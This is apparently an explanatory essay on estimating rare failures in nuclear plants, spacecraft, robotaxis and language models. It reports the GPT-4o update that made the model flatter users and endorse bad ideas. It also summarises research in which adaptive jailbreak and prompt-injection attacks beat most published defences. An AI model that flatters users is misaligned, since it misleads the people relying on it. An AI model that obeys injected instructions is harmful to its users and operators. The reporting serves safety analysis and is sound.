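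An observer who starts out confident in the program will end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the starting opinion rather than the test, so the observer needs good reasons for the opinion. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible reasons, including a careful development process, steady improvement during testing and models of the program's structure. Combining this evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind does alone, but they concluded that even the combination falls well short of what the most demanding systems require.

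Standards bodies seem unsure how to handle this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Another, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while noting that it is extremely difficult to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

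Airliners full of software fly safely every day, and nothing in these arguments implies that the software is bad. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can demonstrate that before the aircraft carries passengers. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a century to collect three billion hours, and the engineers would presumably change the software many times in that period. Butler and Finelli saw only two honest responses, and found neither very appealing: accept a more modest target, or stop claiming that experiments had shown the failure rate.

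### Near misses that look like successes

A system keeps producing evidence about its risks after testing ends and it enters service. Much of that evidence consists of near misses, which people are surprisingly bad at interpreting.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had found damage to these rings after several of the 24 earlier shuttle flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the company that made the boosters came to accept this damage. Each time they found it, they analysed it, judged that there was still a safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then compared the next damaged ring with the damage they had already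 accepted, instead of with the original design, which allowed none. The managers were mostly following the rules as they did this. Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance".

The night before the launch, the booster company's engineers warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. They advised against launching below 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, but could not convince NASA. Their argument looked weak because the discussion focused on flights with ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. It found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 19 °C or above and on all four flights at 17 °C or below.

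NASA was also too reassured by its successful flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, whereas working engineers put it at about one in 100. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, 24 successful flights are compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight, so the record was too short to show whether the managers or the engineers were right.

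Dillon and Tinsley (2008) hypothesize in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count near misses as successes, even though chance helped prevent a failure, and therefore feel safer. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices, although the calculated risk had not changed.

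Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports later studies by the same researchers on floods and hurricanes, in which both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

People can often see the same near miss in two ways, and how they see it affects how much risk they take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes this as the difference between a "resilient" near miss, in which good work prevented the accident, and a "vulnerable" one, in which luck did.

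Feeling reassured by a near miss is sometimes rational, though. Seven shuttle flights with damaged rings came home, which is some evidence that a damaged ring does not usually destroy a shuttle. But seven flights are too few to rule out a risk of up to 35% for each flight with damage, and the same flights showed that damage was common. The experiments also have limits, since people in them have little to lose and no colleagues to persuade. They show that people misread near misses even without the organisational pressures Vaughan describes, but not how much of the Challenger decision this misreading explains.

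### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. When a very strong earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, as they should. The earthquake also cut every connection to the grid. The plant had several power lines, but they came from only two substations, and the earthquake disabled both.

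The tsunami peaked at about 15:37. The four worst-hit reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached 14 metres. It flooded the emergency diesel generators, the seawater pumps that removed heat, many of the batteries and much of the wiring. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all electricity, and Unit 3 soon had only its batteries. The only emergency generator still supplying power was an air-cooled one at Unit 6. According to TEPCO's analysis, the fuel in Unit 1 began to suffer damage about three hours later. Units 2 and 3 followed over the next three days. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

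The plant had many backup machines, but according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the generators and switching equipment were all in or near the plant, where the same wave could reach them. For a flood, the shared fraction β was close to 100%. Plans for a power failure also relied on the batteries surviving, so the emergency manual did not cover what to do when the control rooms lost their instruments and lights.

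The commission, appointed by parliament and independent of the government, concluded that this was foreseeable. The builders had relied on the knowledge of the 1960s, and researchers had since warned repeatedly that a tsunami could exceed the builders' assumptions. From 2006, TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a wave somewhat higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactors. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about these risks but gave it no specific instructions.

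In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave of more than 10 metres could strike the plant. According to *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("Lessons from Fukushima"), a campaign report, the plant could withstand 5.7 metres. Japanese press reports copied in *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) say that the people who saw the estimate included Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the department responsible for nuclear sites and later an executive vice president. A TEPCO manager, Junichi Matsumoto, told reporters after the accident that the estimate came from "an extreme simulation". The simulation assumed that an earthquake like one further north in 1896 would happen off Fukushima. TEPCO had decided that it did not need to publish the result or change the plant. It told NISA about the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

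The commission criticized how TEPCO and NISA used probability. Both decided that a risk was too unlikely to matter before doing any calculation to support that conclusion. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was too unlikely to need countermeasures. It also justified waiting by arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to guide decisions about tsunamis. NISA told the operators that they did not have to consider a complete loss of power because the probability was small, then asked them to write a report explaining why.

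A rough estimate would have been enough to cause concern. Geological evidence suggested that very large tsunamis flooded the surrounding region about once in 1,000 years, which gives a 4% chance of one during 40 years of operation. A common goal for existing reactors is less than one damaged core in 10,000 years. If even one in ten of those tsunamis flooded the plant and damaged a core, tsunamis alone would have reached that limit.

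Investigators know in hindsight which warning came true, but a company like TEPCO must receive many that don't. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence because it did not think they could have foreseen such a large tsunami. That is a reasonable defence for not building an enormous sea wall, but a weaker one for leaving the emergency power within reach of the water, since moving a generator uphill is fairly cheap and helps against any flood. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought sound managers would act on a risk they could not rule out, even before scientists had settled the details.

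The commission also thought that the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami hit, perhaps by cracking a small pipe. It suspected that TEPCO preferred to blame the tsunami because it was less expected than the earthquake. The commission could not determine whether the earthquake had caused damage, because the equipment was inside a reactor building that nobody could enter.

### What can be said for the method

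Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's planning for severe accidents covered internal causes, such as operator error, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis altogether. TEPCO had no full calculation showing that the tsunami would be harmless, so the common account of Fukushima as a failure of probabilistic risk assessment seems at most half right. A proper assessment would have required someone to give tsunamis a probability greater than zero and defend it.

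The approach that preceded PRA also relied on a list of scenarios. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this cautious, qualitative approach, in which engineers designed a reactor to survive a set of "design basis" accidents. The engineers had no frequencies they could use to check whether they had chosen the right accidents.

The best argument for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) comes from the 1975 study that Wellock describes. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. It assigned the study to Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, one of its own staff. They spent three years and $3 million on it, and greatly improved the fault trees they borrowed from NASA and the aircraft industry. The resulting report, the NRC's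 *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), has an appendix on event trees, many of them for accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water.

Rasmussen's team had little data, so the probabilities were very uncertain, but the executive summary presented them very confidently. Critics attacked the summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. According to Wellock's history, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC accepted the criticism, disowned the summary and told its staff to be careful with PRA.

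Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had not predicted this particular accident, and its probabilities were no more reliable than before. But anyone who had read past its reassuring summary to the list of likely paths to a meltdown would have seen that small leaks and operator error were important contributors to the risk. After the accident, investigators called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC was using it in licensing and to set priorities for research and inspection.

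One success doesn't prove that the method works, because a study with enough scenarios will contain something like the next accident. Still, the episode suggests that a PRA's ranking of weaknesses can be useful even when its estimate of total risk is badly wrong, since many errors affect all the listed scenarios in the same direction. A plant owner who learns that small leaks matter more than large ones can act on that without believing any particular number. The total is much less trustworthy, yet it is the figure people quote to show that a plant is safe. Neither the total nor the ranking accounts for scenarios that are not on the list.

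### Repairs

Adding a shared-failure term is the easiest fix, and it removes the most absurd estimates, but β is hard to choose. Engineers estimate it from past failures, and few of those are joint failures. A value based on maintenance mistakes at many plants may also be far too low for a plant exposed to flooding from the sea. Large external events are better treated as separate scenarios.

Engineers can prepare for scenarios they haven't foreseen by assuming that a function has been lost, whatever the cause. A planner who assumes that a plant has lost all electricity does not have to think of a tsunami. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas of a plant to explosions or fire. The National Diet of Japan's commission believed that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on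 and TEPCO had adopted them, although nobody had designed them for tsunamis.

Risk assessments can also include near misses. The NRC has a programme that puts real incidents into a risk model of the plant and calculates how likely each was to damage the reactor. A stuck valve that did no harm then has a probability attached, which makes it harder to count as a success. This only works if the model contains the path that the incident nearly took, but an incident that doesn't fit the model is still useful because it reveals a gap in the model.

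Statisticians have tried to get more out of a clean test record. Conservative Bayesian methods let an assessor state a limited belief and then assume the worst about everything else. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous defect at all, perhaps because of a mathematical proof that covers most of its behaviour. The engineer wants to be 95% sure that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that, if there is a defect, the failure rate is only just above that limit, because such a defect is the hardest to detect. After n tests without a failure,

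confidence = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/10,000)^n)

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 tests, whereas the 3/n rule requires 30,000. The two kinds of 95% differ slightly in meaning, so the comparison shows only roughly how much testing is avoided. If the 90% is wrong, so is the result. Even with three quarters less testing, the most demanding targets remain impractical to verify, since a target of one failure in a billion hours would still take about 85,000 years of testing.

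*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a cleverer use that Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found for such a belief. Suppose a system has two parts, either of which can prevent an accident. One is complicated, and testing shows that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is so simple that an engineer can be 99% sure it has no defect. If we cautiously assume that a defect would make the simple part fail whenever the complicated one does, the chance that both fail is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

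This multiplication is sounder than the one used for the generators. A difficult input can make both programs fail, but it cannot make the simple program more likely to contain a defect, because the defect is either there or not before any input arrives. However, if both programs come from the same mistaken specification, the engineer's doubts about them are no longer independent, and the multiplied probability is again too low.

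A group at MIT has worked on the opposite problem of how to learn as much as possible from a rare failure that has already happened once. Their example is Southwest Airlines, whose schedule collapsed in December 2022 after a winter storm around Denver. Over ten days, the airline stranded more than 2 million passengers and lost $750 million. According to Quality Digest's *Learning How to Predict Rare Kinds of Failures* (2025), the researchers combine the sparse data on such a failure with the much larger record of normal operation, and work backwards to its probable causes. Many explanations could fit a single failure, but the normal record helps exclude some of them because it shows how a delay in one city usually affects flights in another.

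The researchers hope that airlines and others will use this method to change their systems before the next collapse. It could make a past failure much more informative, but it needs at least one failure to start from, and the owners of a plant that has never flooded have none. Relying on ordinary days is also a problem because they show how an airline's network behaves while it still has spare aircraft and crews, and it may behave quite differently once those run out.

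## How edge cases arise in AI systems

A fault tree for a nuclear plant starts from a list of parts and what each part should do. Nobody can write such a list for a system that learned its behaviour from examples, because people can learn little from reading its weights. The system can still have ordinary latent defects, but it also has sources of edge cases that the fare program and Ariane 5's guidance unit lacked.

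### What changes when behaviour is learned

A programmer could have fixed the fare program by adding a rule that no journey lasts less than zero minutes. Much of what people want from a language model has no limit that clear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had a written principle against flattery, but no test in its release process measured it, and the principle does not define where encouragement becomes flattery. The failure appeared in ordinary conversations, so it was an edge case only in the sense that the designers had not prepared for it.

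Training also puts little emphasis on rare inputs, because it usually reduces the average error over all examples. Suppose one driving example in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road. A change to the model's weights that gets this example wrong and two ordinary ones right lowers the average error, so training tends to keep it. Developers can add more examples of people lying in the road, or make each one count for more, but only after they have thought of the problem.

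*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links models' factual errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's from another's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model guesses when it doesn't know, and later training can teach it to decline instead.

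Even a well-trained system can fail often under distribution shift, when the mix of inputs it meets in use differs from the mix it was trained or tested on. Suppose one junction in 10,000 has a dead traffic light, and a driverless car gets stuck at one in 50 of those. It then gets stuck once in 500,000 junctions. If a power cut turns off half the lights in the city, the same car with the same software gets stuck once in 100. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left many of Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the street.

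An attacker doesn't have to wait for the mix to change. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompts that make a language model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. For most of the defences, the original tests had found that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests used a fixed set of attacks, which is a poor guide to what happens when someone searches for inputs that work. The 3/n bound doesn't help here either, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

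Finally, a language model can produce a rare output from an ordinary input. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a common precaution called top-p sampling. The software picks from only the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

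Suppose a passenger asks the railway's help desk whether a ticket is valid, and it is. The model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, "certainly" 9.5%, "no" 0.4% and everything else 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps only "yes" and "certainly", so it can never answer "no". With a threshold of 0.999, it also keeps "no" and gives that wrong answer to about one passenger in 250. Always choosing the most probable token would remove this risk, but it would not help when the most probable token is wrong.

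### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Several of these problems occurred together in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, since the company was trying to regain its regulators' trust.

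At 9:29 p.m. the taxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will cross the taxi's lane, and keeps accelerating |
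| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | Has raised the speed from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in it |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that cross, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Holds the speed at about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Recognises her as a pedestrian only intermittently |
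| −0.25 | | Brakes because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a collision from the side |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph | Tries to pull over |
| 5.8 | One wheel has been slipping against her legs | Detects a fault in the car's movement and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops about 20 feet further on | |

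The first mistakes were in prediction. Cruise used a learned model to forecast where people and vehicles would go, and it correctly forecast that the woman would be out of the taxi's lane in time. The software used these forecasts to check whether anyone would cross the taxi's path, but not whether two other road users would hit each other. Koopman thinks that accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk may also have broken a California traffic rule, and that it left less time to deal with a surprise.

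After the impact, the software estimated where the woman was from the last positions recorded before the collision. She had been so close to the bumper that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a side collision.

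The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Without either the wrong location or the wrong label, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as part of a person.

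Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense. The rule about pulling over made sense for minor collisions, especially after the city had complained about robotaxis blocking streets. As with the shutdown rule on Ariane 5, the designers chose a response for one kind of event, and the system applied it to another. Koopman argues that after any collision, the car should have waited for a person to approve further movement. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

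The two analyses differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. According to the technical report published by Cruise, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need more than a second to react. The report adds that the taxi might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the report's calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact completely. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Nobody disputes the second part of the accident, since Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

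### Was it an edge case?

The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground its cars until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Koopman warns about this kind of excuse.

When a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, it was the first such injury in over five million miles. But that record could not show that these injuries were extremely rare, because one event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in about 900,000 miles and one in about 200 million.

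How unusual a failure seems depends partly on how broadly one describes it. In the Cruise crash, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which is an unusual event. But in a recall notice quoted by NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise described the defect more broadly, as a risk that its car would wrongly pull over after hitting any pedestrian who was close to the ground in front of it. That includes anyone who trips in front of the car, with no other vehicle involved. The broader description is more useful to an engineer because it covers all the cases in which the same software would do the same thing.

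### What followed for the fleet and the company

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Within days the company stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Every car had the same defect, so Cruise could not safely keep part of the fleet running.

Koopman thinks the way Cruise handled the news did more damage than the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it and waited for questions, but poor internet connections spoiled the video in several meetings. The company also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash.

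The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had seen did not prove that Cruise meant to mislead its regulators. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission makes the firm's conclusion look too generous. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, and NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision.

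Vogt resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024 GM (2024) announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business. By then it had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so it is hard to say how much the crash contributed to the decision. The crash did set Cruise back by a year, during which its competitor Waymo kept driving.

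### How many miles are enough

Test driving can show how often driverless cars fail, but measuring rare failures takes a great many miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

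When it was published, RAND's *Driving to Safety* made a strong case that companies could not prove their self-driving cars safe before selling rides in them. It is now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo has since collected much of the mileage needed for that proof while carrying paying passengers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's crash record over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%), and junction crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (95% interval 76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists 82%. The researchers divided the crashes into 11 types and found none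 in which Waymo did significantly worse.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Choosing a fair human benchmark is harder, because people do not report every minor crash and the researchers had to estimate how many are missing. The crash data also come from the federal reporting system to which Cruise sent its incomplete report, but a company would struggle to hide enough injury crashes to produce a gap this large.

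The record provides much less evidence about deaths. By September 2025 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. At RAND's human rate, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one in four chance of causing no deaths. Each death also raises the distance needed to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers.

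| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A much safer fleet could still fail this test, because even with a true death rate 80% below the human one, it would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. A count of fatal crashes involving a Waymo includes this one, although better driving by the Waymo could not have prevented it.

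The fall in injury crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, since most fatal crashes begin like other serious ones. But deaths could also come from rare failures that human drivers do not have, such as driving off with a person under the car. A Cruise car did this, and the company had no earlier event of that kind on record.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

Engineers learn very little from most miles driven, because they are uneventful. Simulation lets engineers concentrate on moments that could end in a crash. One method is importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling conditions where it is more common, then weighting the results to correct for the change.

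Suppose one in every 10,000 lane changes in front of a driverless car is dangerously sharp, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. Ordinary simulation would produce one crash per million lane changes. If engineers make half of the simulated lane changes sharp, they get one crash in 200. Sharp lane changes are now 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is still 1/200 × 1/5,000, or one in a million, but the engineers can collect 100 crashes from 20,000 simulated lane changes instead of 100 million.

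Real traffic has too many variables for anyone to choose the dangerous cases by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to find these cases. They removed uneventful moments from the training data, so the simulated cars learned only from moments when a manoeuvre could cause a crash. They then corrected the results with weights. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

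Engineers can also test software on reconstructions of real accidents. In a 2021 study, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%, and in the cases where it made no difference, another vehicle had hit its car from behind. The study gives useful evidence about deaths that road mileage can't yet provide, but Waymo ran it and included only the kinds of crashes that human drivers cause.

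Both methods depend on someone putting the right events into the simulator. The weights are only as good as the estimate of how often real drivers behave that way, and an event the simulator cannot produce gets a probability of zero, like a scenario missing from a fault tree. To find Cruise's defect, testers needed to simulate a person lying against the front bumper and continue the simulation after the collision, but they did not need to imagine the Nissan. After the crash, though, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian, which suggests they were still thinking about the exact event.

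### Defects in the software around a model

An AI system can also fail without any fault in what the model learned. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. The company eventually found three separate defects in the software that runs the models and delivers their answers.

| Defect | Introduced | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
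| A wrong setting gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A change to token selection exposed a defect in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, and possibly from two other models |

The first defect initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the defect was active had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Many others had no trouble, partly because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so the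 reports seemed to contradict each other.

A workaround had hidden the third defect for months. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and engineers added the workaround. They later traced the problem to a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, which could rank different tokens first. The following August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

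The workaround had also been hiding a second problem. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make errors only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) and certain models, it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the behaviour. Engineers went back to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

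Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released changes to small groups first. It says these checks missed the defects partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token doesn't always spoil the final answer. It also says that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and that each defect had different symptoms on different hardware.

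A standard evaluation could have revealed little at first. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and sending requests to the wrong server spoils half of the answers that would have been right. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score falls from 80% to 79.7%. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points, so reliably detecting the difference would take more than 100,000 questions. With 16% affected, the score falls to 73.6%, which is easy to see, but only if the evaluation's questions are routed the same way as users' requests.

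Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped isolate the defects. Users had an advantage over the evaluations because together they sent far more requests than any test set contains, under whatever conditions the servers were in. But their complaints took most of August to stand out from the usual ones.

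## Estimating rare language-model failures before release

Before release, a developer has no users to report rare failures and must rely on a test set. If a model passes all 10,000 tests in the set, the 3/n bound means it could still fail on three requests in 10,000, or 300,000 in a billion. Running more tests helps, but someone has to judge each answer, and finding the rarest failures would take billions of tests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures.

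### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Suppose the railway's help desk gives wrong advice to one passenger in 10,000. Perhaps one question in 10,000 concerns a train in the repeated hour, and the model gets that question wrong every time. Or perhaps the model gets any given question wrong one time in 10,000, because the software picks tokens at random. Testers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same question many times, but not by asking each question once, since that would produce about one failure in 10,000 either way.

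A language model that gives one wrong answer in 10,000 may fail every time on one rare topic, or it may fail at random on any question. Engineers can search for the topic and fix the model's answers on it, but until they do, a person who knows the topic can cause a failure on every attempt. Random failures have no topic to find, and anyone who asks the same question 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Most real models presumably fail in both ways, with a few questions much more likely to go wrong than the rest.

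### Forecasting from near failures

A test set with no failures still contains information about risk, because the model comes closer to failing on some queries than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this closeness as an elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query makes the model produce a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will probably look safe in ten tries, but it is much more worrying than a query at 0.0001%.

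Their forecast takes six steps:

1. Collect a test set, say 1,000 queries, of the same kind that users will send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query. One way is to sample hundreds of answers and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the model's own token probabilities give p without any sampling.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
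4. Rank the queries. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches.
5. Fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity.
6. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

In the invented example below, the elicitation probability is 0.01% for the one-in-100 query and 0.1% for the one-in-1,000 query. The line passes through only these two points to keep the arithmetic short.

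| Rarity of the query | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| One in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| One in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| One in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2% (forecast) |
| One in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5% (forecast) |

Each step down the table adds 0.29 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by three quarters. The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. A straight line through log p would instead multiply the probability by ten at each step, giving 10% at one in 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% at one in ten million.

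The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For a broad class of distributions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which each tenfold increase in rarity adds the same amount to the score. They give theoretical reasons to expect this pattern, but a particular model may not follow it.

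The 2% in the table is the forecast for the single worst query among 100,000. A developer may care more about the chance of at least one bad answer when users ask each of the 100,000 queries once, which the exposure formula gives with a different p for each query. If the line in the example holds for the whole top 1% of queries, those 1,000 queries would produce an average of about 0.5 failures, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. The many slightly risky queries together contribute far more to this risk than the worst one. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous.

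### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had only been pre-trained. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions for making them. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. Most forecasts of the worst query were for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

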